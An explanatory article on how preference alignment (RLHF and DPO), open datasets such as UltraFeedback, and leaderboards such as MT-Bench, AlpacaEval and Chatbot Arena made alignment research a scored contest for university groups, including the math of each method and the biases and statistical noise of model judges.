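# Open preference datasets and chatbot leaderboards as incentives for academic alignment research

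## What preference alignment is and how it became a contest

Preference alignment trains a language model on judgements of which of two answers is better, and is one of the steps that turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had developed the method on large models by 2022, using paid human judges. During 2023, university groups became able to do it too, as they gained access to judgement datasets that anyone could download, a much simpler training method, and public rankings that scored any chat model. Researchers began to compete for high scores, and they still disagree about how the competition affected their field.

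In the wider field, alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, including systems far more capable than today's. Preference alignment covers only the part of that problem that a judge can see by reading two answers side by side.

### From examples to comparisons

A language model first learns to predict text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and it writes by drawing one token after another. At this stage it is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about a state governor, an executive order and the 2009 calendar, whereas an assistant should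 stop after the name.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first correction. Trainers collect prompts with good example answers and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), whose recipe became the standard, used about 13,000 prompts for this step. The project, at OpenAI, employed about 40 contractors to write and judge answers, and produced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. SFT teaches a model the form of a conversation, but it includes no examples of what to avoid, and good examples take skill and time to write.

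People often find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to write an ideal one. A preference pair records this judgement as a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank four to nine answers to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. They gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The judgements were noisy, with two contractors agreeing about 73% of the time. To save money, the team collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons.

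A reward model turns these pairs into a score for any answer. It is typically a copy of the SFT model whose last layer puts out a single number in place of a next token. Trainers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

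Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen (winning) answer, $y_l$ the rejected (losing) one and $r$ the score. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a chosen answer that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the human choices in the data as probable as possible under this formula.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model as a stand-in for the human judge. The language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the language model towards higher scores. Left unchecked, this goes wrong. The reward model is reliable only on answers like those in its training data, and a search for high scores will sooner or later turn up strange answers that it overrates. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the SFT model:

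$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

In this objective, $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts from a dataset $D$ and over the model's own answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over those answers, and it is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. A larger $\beta$ penalizes $\pi$ more for diverging from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

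Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues specified that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. They had the contractors put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. A preference label therefore depends a good deal on the instructions given to the person labelling.

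### What kept universities out

Ouyang and colleagues report that the RLHF run for their largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. This saving was little help to groups that had no model like GPT-3 to start from, and those groups faced other obstacles as well.

Labels were one of them. Lambert puts the data budgets that open groups could not afford at roughly $100,000 to $1 million. Some free data existed, including 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic with human preference labels, but a group that wanted judgements of its own model's answers still had to pay for them.

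PPO also keeps four models in memory: the model in training, the frozen reference, the reward model, and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect so that the algorithm can tell a good answer from an easy prompt. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) estimated that full PPO on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters takes about 220 gigabytes, while the GPU they used held 80. Even at Microsoft, they skipped full PPO because of its "extreme cost". LoRA, a shortcut that trains small add-on matrices instead of the main weights, cut the requirement to 68 gigabytes, so memory alone did not shut everyone out.

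Failed runs were probably the bigger deterrent. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), Zheng, Dou and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance described repeated failures and strong sensitivity to settings. They argued that the cost of trial and error kept researchers from attempting RLHF. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes how the reward would suddenly drop and the model would collapse. Training was unstable with batches of 2,048 examples and with batches of 128. A workaround reached much higher rewards, but training still collapsed easily after 10 to 20 iterations.

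Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, a Stanford-led project, listed the obstacles facing outside researchers: costly data, no trustworthy evaluation and no reference code. To reduce the cost of data, they used AI feedback, or preference labels from a language model, at about 6 dollars per thousand outputs, about one-fiftieth of what crowdworkers would charge. To evaluate models, they used a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a model's answer to a fixed baseline's answer. Their own PPO code raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 44% to 55%. RLHF was thus possible at a well-equipped university by May 2023, though it was still easy to get wrong.

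### Direct preference optimization

That same month, another Stanford group removed the reinforcement learning step. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) started from the RLHF objective above, which has an exact analytical solution. Their method, DPO, uses that solution to train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

The derivation is short. Write the KL penalty as an average over the model's answers, divide everything by $\beta$ and flip the sign. Maximising the objective is then the same as minimising

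$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right]$$

Now build a new distribution. Take the reference model, multiply the probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and divide by the total, $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right)$$

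In these terms the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$, averaged over prompts. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimal model is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference model reweighted towards answers with high rewards.

This is no use as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and far too expensive to estimate. Rafailov and colleagues read the formula backwards instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

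$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is the probability of a human choice written entirely in terms of language models. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, ask that the recorded choices be as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss:

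$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$D$ is now the set of preference pairs, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. As before, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and rejected answers, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen SFT model, $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is kept close to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, $\sigma$ is the function that turns a difference into a probability, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. Each log ratio measures how much more or less probable an answer has become since training began.

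Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and, partway through training, the log ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen answer is about seven times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the rejected one about one-twentieth as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, so the modelled preference, $\sigma(0.5)$, is 0.62 and the loss, $-\log\sigma(0.5)$, is 0.47. At the start of training, both log ratios were zero, the preference was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69. The strength of each update is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the wrong order, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38, so a pair contributes less to training as the model learns to order it correctly.

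DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log ratios, so log ratios of −1 and −6 would produce the same loss as any other pair with that gap. Lambert notes that in practice the training lowers the probability of both answers, with effects that nobody understands well.

In practice, DPO needs no critic and no newly generated answers during training. It uses two models, one of which is frozen, so a researcher can compute the frozen model's probabilities once in advance and then remove it from memory.

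The evidence that DPO also gave better models was weaker. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare model summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones, and DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. For dialogue, they could not get a public PPO model to beat Pythia-2.8B, the base model for their own DPO model, so they compared DPO with a rough substitute for PPO. None of the models had more than 6 billion parameters. Their claim to have lowered the barrier to preference training did not depend on these results, and it has held up better than most claims of the period, although it took some months to show. According to Lambert, no clearly influential DPO model appeared until the autumn, when developers found that the method needed unusually low learning rates (smaller steps at each update).

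DPO also trains on a fixed file of answers, often from other models, while RLHF keeps generating new ones. Lambert considers this one likely reason reinforcement learning can reach better results. But a fixed file is ideal for a contest, because two groups with the same file, base model and judge can compare training methods by changing a few lines of code.

### From ChatGPT to a contest

The other pieces appeared over about two years, on top of base models such as Meta's LLaMA and Mistral 7B, which outside groups could download and train further.

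- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT and credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" in its models.
- Spring 2023: The makers of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, evaluated it with GPT-4, as they recall on the site of Arena, an early use of a model judge (a strong language model that scores or compares other models' answers).
- 3 May 2023: Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, presented a public site that ranks models by users' blind votes between two anonymous answers.
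- Later in May 2023: Rafailov and colleagues published DPO.
- By October 2023: The free dataset UltraFeedback offered 64,000 prompts, each with four answers and GPT-4's ratings of them.
- October 2023: Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, applied DPO to UltraFeedback and obtained a competitive small chat model after a few hours of training, without any human labels.
- December 2023: LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) named a DPO-trained model, Tulu-2-DPO-70B, as one of the two best open models on the site.
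- 2024: Researchers published a stream of DPO variants, methods that change DPO's loss function, and Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, later needed a four-branch taxonomy to sort the literature.
- November 2024: The Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3, which added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to the usual preference training, and much of the field's attention has since moved that way.

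Researchers interpret this history in three ways. The favourable interpretation is that free data and public scoring opened alignment research to people without a labelling budget or a large computing cluster. Lambert, one of Zephyr's developers, calls the lower barrier to entry the most important effect of DPO and related methods, and Liu and colleagues write about democratising the field.

Critics answer that the scores became the goal. If researchers can advance their careers with a higher win rate, they will work on whatever raises the judge's ratings, including longer answers and small changes to a loss function, and will neglect questions that no leaderboard covers. Tunstall and colleagues, for instance, trained and tested for helpfulness and stated that they had left safety aside.

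The open datasets and leaderboards may also have had less effect than either side says. Lambert also describes academic papers of the time as "just scratching the surface" of what companies did after pretraining, and he judges the choice of algorithm far less important than the initial model and the data. If he is right, the contest gave universities little influence over how companies align their models, and it diverted little work that would otherwise have had such influence.

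## How chatbots are scored by model judges and public votes

Whether the contest helped or harmed research depends partly on what its scores measured. Of the four scores that mattered most, three come from model judges, which can assess a new model in minutes for a few dollars, and one comes from public votes on Chatbot Arena.

| Instrument | Prompts | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 fixed questions, each with a follow-up | GPT-4 | Average mark from 1 to 10 |
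| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 fixed instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard (first version) | 500 fixed prompts taken from Chatbot Arena | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate against an early GPT-4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Whatever visitors type | Visitors | Arena score |

### Marks out of ten

People strongly preferred chat models to the base models underneath them, but exams such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, hardly distinguished the two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench to measure this difference. It has ten questions in each of eight categories, including role-play, reasoning and coding, and every question has a follow-up. For one question, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii and must then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

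For each of the two answers, GPT-4 writes a short explanation and then gives a mark from 1 to 10. Its instructions list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as things to consider. A model's MT-Bench score is the average of its 160 marks. In June 2023, the base model LLaMA-13B scored 2.61. Vicuna-13B, a chat model trained from it, scored 6.39, and GPT-4 itself scored 8.99.

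Much of that gain required little data. Zheng and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter Vicuna on about 3,000 selected conversations and another on a dataset nearly 80 times as large. The two models scored almost the same on MT-Bench, at 5.95 and 6.00, but 37.3 and 47.1 on MMLU. The base model had already scored 35.2 on MMLU before this training. The team concluded that a little good data quickly teaches a model a style that GPT-4 rates highly, without adding much knowledge. This was encouraging for small research groups, but it also meant that a high MT-Bench score was weak evidence of a more capable model.

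### Win rates against a baseline

A mark given to one answer on its own can miss small differences between two good answers. AlpacaEval, from the Stanford group behind AlpacaFarm, uses comparisons instead. The model under test and a fixed baseline model each answer the same 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into a public demo. The judge then sees both answers in random order and says which it prefers. The raw win rate is the average preference:

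$$\text{win rate}(m,b) = \frac{100}{805}\sum_{x} f(z_m, z_b, x)$$

Here $m$ is the model under test, $b$ is the baseline, $z_m$ and $z_b$ are their answers to instruction $x$, and $f$ is the judge's preference for $z_m$, from 0 to 1. In the first version of AlpacaEval, $f$ was 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 when the two answers were identical. The second version uses the probability the judge assigns to its verdict, so a weak preference for $z_m$ might count as 0.6. A model compared with itself scores 50%.

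A model's win rate depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. The first version of AlpacaEval used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and GPT-4 beat it 95.3% of the time according to AlpacaEval's documentation, which left little room for better models to score higher. The second version used GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4's raw win rate on that version was 23.6%. The paper also introduced the length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

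Arena-Hard is a later attempt to use harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, began with 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena. They removed duplicates, long conversations and non-English prompts, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. They then used GPT-4 Turbo to count how many of seven desirable qualities each prompt had, such as being specific or requiring expert knowledge. They discarded prompts with fewer than six, along with topics that scored poorly on average, and drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. The resulting 500 prompts lean heavily towards technical problems.

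For each prompt, the Arena-Hard judge writes its own answer first and then compares the tested model's answer with the baseline's. It chooses one of five verdicts, ranging from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. A statistical fit like Chatbot Arena's converts these verdicts into a win rate with a confidence interval.

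### From public votes to an Arena score

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any prompt and receives two answers side by side from models the site has picked. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the answers, declaring a tie or rejecting both. The site reveals which models wrote them only after the vote, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. LMSYS, the university collaboration that started the site, filtered out conversations that mentioned a model's or company's name. It also showed pairs of similar models more often, because votes on those pairs are the most informative.

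LMSYS ranks chatbots by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the votes. Reward models use the same model, but LMSYS gives a score to each chatbot instead of each answer. It chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. It weights each vote by one divided by the probability that the site would show that pair, so that the pairs shown most often do not dominate the result. LMSYS first used Elo, the chess system that adjusts ratings after every game, but Elo ratings depend on the order in which the votes arrive.

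The published Arena scores still use the chess scale, as Lambert (2024) notes in *ChatBotArena*. On that scale, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the Arena scores of chatbots $i$ and $j$. Suppose one model is 100 points ahead of another. Then $10^{-100/400}$ is 0.562, and 1 divided by 1.562 is 0.64. The higher model should win about 64% of decided votes and lose the other 36%. A lead of 5 points, which is often enough to change places near the top, corresponds to 50.7%.

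Giving each model a single score is a strong simplification. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, the formula gives A a 76% chance of beating C, regardless of how voters chose between A and C directly. A single score also can't show that A is better at code and C at poetry.

LMSYS publishes a confidence interval with every score and uses these intervals to set the official ranks. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so several models can share first place. In January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or around 8,000 votes per model. With that many votes against evenly matched opponents whose scores were known exactly, a model's score would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of roughly 4 points. The total had passed 3 million votes by April 2025, according to *The Leaderboard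 Illusion* (2025), a critique of the site's practices, including its private testing of unreleased models.

To check the quality of the votes, LMSYS had Berkeley graduate students, serving as experts, also judge a sample of the comparisons without knowing which model had written which answer. They spent three to five minutes on each comparison, looking up facts. Visitors agreed with an individual expert 73% to 83% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 79% of the time on one pair of models and 90% on the other. LMSYS attributed most of the difference to visitors overlooking factual errors. This probably helps weaker models, since GPT-4 Turbo beat Llama-2-13B in 81% of the visitors' votes but in 87% and 89% of the two experts' judgements.

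The voters are also an unusual group, which LMSYS expected to consist mostly of hobbyists and researchers. LMSYS acknowledged that their votes measure helpfulness but not safety. Lambert adds that they receive no instructions beyond choosing the better answer. Many prompts are trivial, like asking a model what it is, and one conversation he found moved from quotas for women in management to whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Even so, he considers the site one of the most successful projects in his field. Nothing else let so many people publicly compare nearly all the leading models.

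### How often GPT-4 agreed with people

The case for replacing voters with a model judge rests largely on an experiment by Zheng and colleagues. They had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers to the MT-Bench questions from six models, ranging from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. This produced about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 then compared the same pairs of answers in both orders. The team defined agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a random question.

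Leaving out ties and cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The common claim that a model judge is as good as a person rests on these figures, but the exclusions removed over a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With everything included, first-turn agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people, while random verdicts would agree 33% of the time. GPT-4 still did about as well as a person, but people often disagree on this task.

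Agreement also rose with the difference between the two models, from about 70% for the most closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for the most unequal. Almost any competent judge can tell GPT-4's answers from LLaMA-13B's.

AlpacaEval's developers ran a similar check with crowdworkers, four for each of about 650 instructions. Their original GPT-4 judge matched the majority of people 69.2% of the time, while a single person matched the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time. A model judge can beat a single person on this measure because individual people are inconsistent. GPT-4 was much more consistent but had systematic biases, and its most common verdict differed from the most common human verdict on 28% of instructions. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge reduces its inconsistency but doesn't remove those biases. Always picking the longer answer matched the majority 62.2%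 of the time, only 7 points less than GPT-4.

Two papers from 2026 suggest caution about comparisons between model judges and people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites research showing that uncertain human labels can make a machine look as good as a person. *PromptOps* recommends comparing a judge's agreement with people with how often people agree with each other, and notes that using a more capable judge model does not automatically remove its biases.

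### Biases in the first judges

Zheng and colleagues also tested judges for position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. They had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, so that the two answers were of similar quality, and showed each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and favoured whichever answer came first in 30%. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, was consistent in only 24% and favoured the first answer in 75%. The test was deliberately hard, since even a person might struggle to choose between such similar answers. The usual remedies are to judge both orders and count a win only if the verdict stays the same, or to randomize the order so that the errors average out.

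"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested whether model judges favor longer answers by taking 23 answers that contained a list and adding a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, but GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, was harder to establish. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The team declined to conclude that the bias existed, because they could not rewrite an answer in another model's style without also changing its quality.

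Model judges could also be misled by the answers they were grading. In one example, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 could work out the total of $280 when asked directly. As a judge, it saw one answer of $115 and another of $295, calculated the three subtotals correctly, and then wrongly added them to get $295. On ten maths questions, each judged with the two answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. When it first solved the problem separately and then saw its own solution as a reference, the number fell to 3.

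### What later tests of judges found

More recent judges are much stronger, but their individual verdicts are still unstable. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge two models' answers to 500 prompts from the second version of Arena-Hard. It judged the same answers three times, with identical instructions and the setting meant to make its output as repeatable as possible. The overall score barely changed (52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100), but between any two runs, an average of 21% of prompts changed from a win to a tie or loss, or the reverse. Similar numbers changed in each direction, so the changes mostly cancelled out.

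Most of this instability came from close calls. When a separate run had produced a tie, 43% of verdicts changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% when the judge had a strong preference. Similarly, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges were highly inconsistent when one strong model wrote all the answers, and that the inconsistency was almost identical when a different model wrote them. Judges seem to have difficulty comparing good, similar answers.

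Changing the instructions had larger effects. When Yorke used shorter instructions that asked for a verdict without reasoning, the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% and the score fell by 4 points. In an earlier experiment, she replaced GPT-4.1 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The score changed by only 0.2 points, but 38% of the individual outcomes changed, about twice as many as when GPT-4.1 judged again.

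A model judge's score averaged over 500 prompts is fairly repeatable, but not enough to fix a model's rank in a crowded table. The three identical runs placed the same model 11th, 7th and 11th of 28. Preference labels from AI feedback are less repeatable, because each usually depends on a single verdict that a second run might well reverse or erase.

There is also better evidence that a model's score depends on its relation to the judge. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, trained two copies of a Mistral model on the same 10,000 instructions, one with answers from GPT-4o and the other with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both copies then answered AlpacaEval's instructions. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers only 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers 60.9% of the time. On the Elo scale used in chess, switching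 the judge from GPT-4o to Claude turned a 7-point lead for the GPT-4o-trained copy into an 81-point lead for the other.

No people judged those answers, so the experiment cannot show which verdict was closer to human taste. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes this as a general problem, since a judge that prefers answers from its own family of models may sometimes be right. Researchers have tried to separate bias from quality by using tasks with checkable answers. But Bansal and Maini's result still raises doubts about the contest of 2023 and 2024, in which groups often trained on GPT-4's ratings and then had a GPT-4 model judge the results. AlpacaEval's developers warned users that the judge might favour models trained on its own output.

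Combining judges from different companies brings their rankings somewhat closer to those of human voters. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than Arena voters did and Anthropic's models lower. Averaging its verdicts with those of Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced the discrepancy. Model judges have a more serious weakness in recognising correct answers. On *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark built to test judges, Arena-Hard's judging method with GPT-4o scored 56.6%, not far above guessing.

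### The error in 805 prompts

Even a perfect judge would leave some uncertainty, because 805 instructions are only a sample of what people might ask. If a model wins half of its comparisons, the standard error of its win rate is

$$100\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{805}} \approx 1.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

This matches the 1.6 to 1.7 points that AlpacaEval's documentation lists for models in the middle of its original table. The second version can have a somewhat smaller error because its judge gives fractional preferences, which vary less than plain wins and losses.

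Now suppose a new training method scores 51.5% and the old one 48.5%. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is $1.76 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 2.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 3-point gain runs from about −2 to +8. Two equally good models would differ by 3 points or more about 23% of the time.

The uncertainty is usually smaller than this because both models answer the same instructions and are compared with the same baseline. An instruction that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, so some of the error cancels when one win rate is subtracted from the other. How much cancels depends on the correlation between the two sets of verdicts. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points, and a 3-point gain still falls short of the usual 95% standard. The correlation would have to exceed about 0.62 for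 the gain to meet that standard. Readers cannot calculate the correlation from the two win rates alone, so a 3-point lead is best treated as tentative evidence unless the researchers report a paired test.

Choosing the highest score from many attempts makes random error a bigger problem. If ten equally good models each had a true win rate of 50%, with independent errors, the highest-scoring one would be expected to score nearly 53%.

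### Why researchers accepted automatic scores

Most university groups could not use Chatbot Arena to develop a model. Lambert notes that a team needed some reputation or a strong model to be listed, and the site could not return a result for every experimental run. Paying people to judge responses instead was slow and expensive. AlpacaEval's developers paid $300 for 1,000 human judgements, which took about ten hours, while their original GPT-4 judge cost under $14 and took 24 minutes. A full evaluation costs about $10 on MT-Bench or AlpacaEval and $20 on Arena-Hard.

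Researchers took agreement with Chatbot Arena as evidence that the low-cost scores were right. The standard measure was Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings have the same order. Dubois and colleagues reported 0.94 for AlpacaEval's raw win rate and 0.98 for the length-controlled version. Papers on new training methods then cited such figures as a reason to trust their results. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several DPO variants, describes AlpacaEval as fast, cheap, replicable and validated against 20,000 human judgements, and quotes its correlation with the Arena. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) notes that correlation was also used to justify the small number of test questions.

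But Dubois and colleagues calculated the 0.98 across 38 very different models, made by many companies and universities. AlpacaEval's raw win rates at the time ran from below 3% for a small early model to 50% for GPT-4 Turbo. Over such a wide range, a ranking can have a high correlation and still put many closely matched models in the wrong order. If 38 models start in the correct order and the first is swapped with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all 19 swapped pairs are wrong, but the Spearman correlation with the correct order is still 0.996.

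Li and colleagues criticised the measure for a related reason. MT-Bench had a correlation of 0.90 with the Arena across 20 leading models, but it gave non-overlapping confidence intervals for only 22.6% of the pairs of models. The figure was 87.4% for Arena-Hard and 83.2% for the length-controlled AlpacaEval. These newer tests were clearly better, though the evidence for them also came mainly from models from different makers.

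In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested automatic rankings on pairs of models with similar Arena scores. They chose pairs whose confidence intervals did not overlap, so voters had detected a real difference. On those pairs, agreement between the automatic rankings and the Arena fell sharply. They also found that the best judge of individual answers does not always produce the best ranking of models, so a more accurate judge would not necessarily solve the problem. They had in mind researchers who compare several versions of one base model, such as a group that trains the same model with DPO and with a DPO variant and reports which one wins.

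## The case that shared data and leaderboards opened the field to universities

The builders of open resources for preference alignment wanted to remove practical obstacles. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) wrote in *ULTRAFEEDBACK* that leading companies had widely adopted learning from feedback but open-source developers had scarcely used it, mainly because they lacked preference data. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and also built Zephyr, offered training recipes in *The Alignment Handbook* (2023) because outsiders could find little guidance on how to train models this way, what data to collect or what to measure.

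On the favourable view, shared data, a recipe that anyone can run and a common score let small groups test ideas they could not otherwise afford, and also let them check one another's results.

### Frictionless reproducibility

The Stanford statistician David Donoho made a general argument of this kind in *Data Science at the Singularity*, which appeared in October 2023, the same month as Zephyr. He attributed the rapid progress of machine learning to what he called frictionless reproducibility, which requires data anyone can download, code anyone can rerun exactly, and challenges. A challenge consists of a public dataset, a fixed measure of success, a group of competitors and a public leaderboard.

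Donoho explains what goes wrong when shared data, shared code or a common challenge is missing. If researchers share data and code but have no challenge, they have no agreed task and no shared score to improve. If they have data and a challenge but keep their code private, as in the $1 million Netflix Prize of 2009, others learn who won but cannot build on the winning method. In much clinical research, privacy rules keep the data closed, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. When all three exist, a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes, change one part and publish the new version for others to improve.

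Donoho thinks machine learning could not have advanced so far in a decade without shared data, code and leaderboards, because far fewer people could have contributed and everyone would have had more doubts about each reported result. He offers this as an alternative to the view that a few large companies monopolise AI research. He presents it as his opinion, based on almost 50 years of experience, and nobody can test it by rerunning the decade without leaderboards. He concedes that arbitrary tweaks can win a close competition by luck, but says that other researchers' scrutiny separates lasting advances from lucky ones, which is why he insists on shared code as well as shared scores.

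Preference alignment met few of Donoho's conditions in 2022. By the end of 2023, outside researchers had UltraFeedback for data, the Handbook for code, and MT-Bench and AlpacaEval for scores.

### A million marks from GPT-4

Cui and colleagues, led from Tsinghua University, built UltraFeedback from 63,967 prompts in six public datasets. They drew 20,000 from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and 10,000 each from two sets of model-written instructions. Many more came from FLAN, a collection of language tasks. To train models to be truthful, they added questions built on false premises and all the questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

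For each prompt, they randomly picked four models from a pool of 17 and had each write an answer. The pool ranged from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. It included several sizes of the same model family, so that no writing style would always go with good answers. Each model also received a randomly chosen principle to follow, such as honesty, which made the answers more varied.

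GPT-4 then rated the roughly 256,000 answers, taking the four answers to each prompt together. It gave each answer separate scores from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, about a million scores in all. The team gave it written standards for every score and asked it to explain its choices. In a separate step, GPT-4 read each answer alone, wrote a critique of it and gave it one overall score from 1 to 10.

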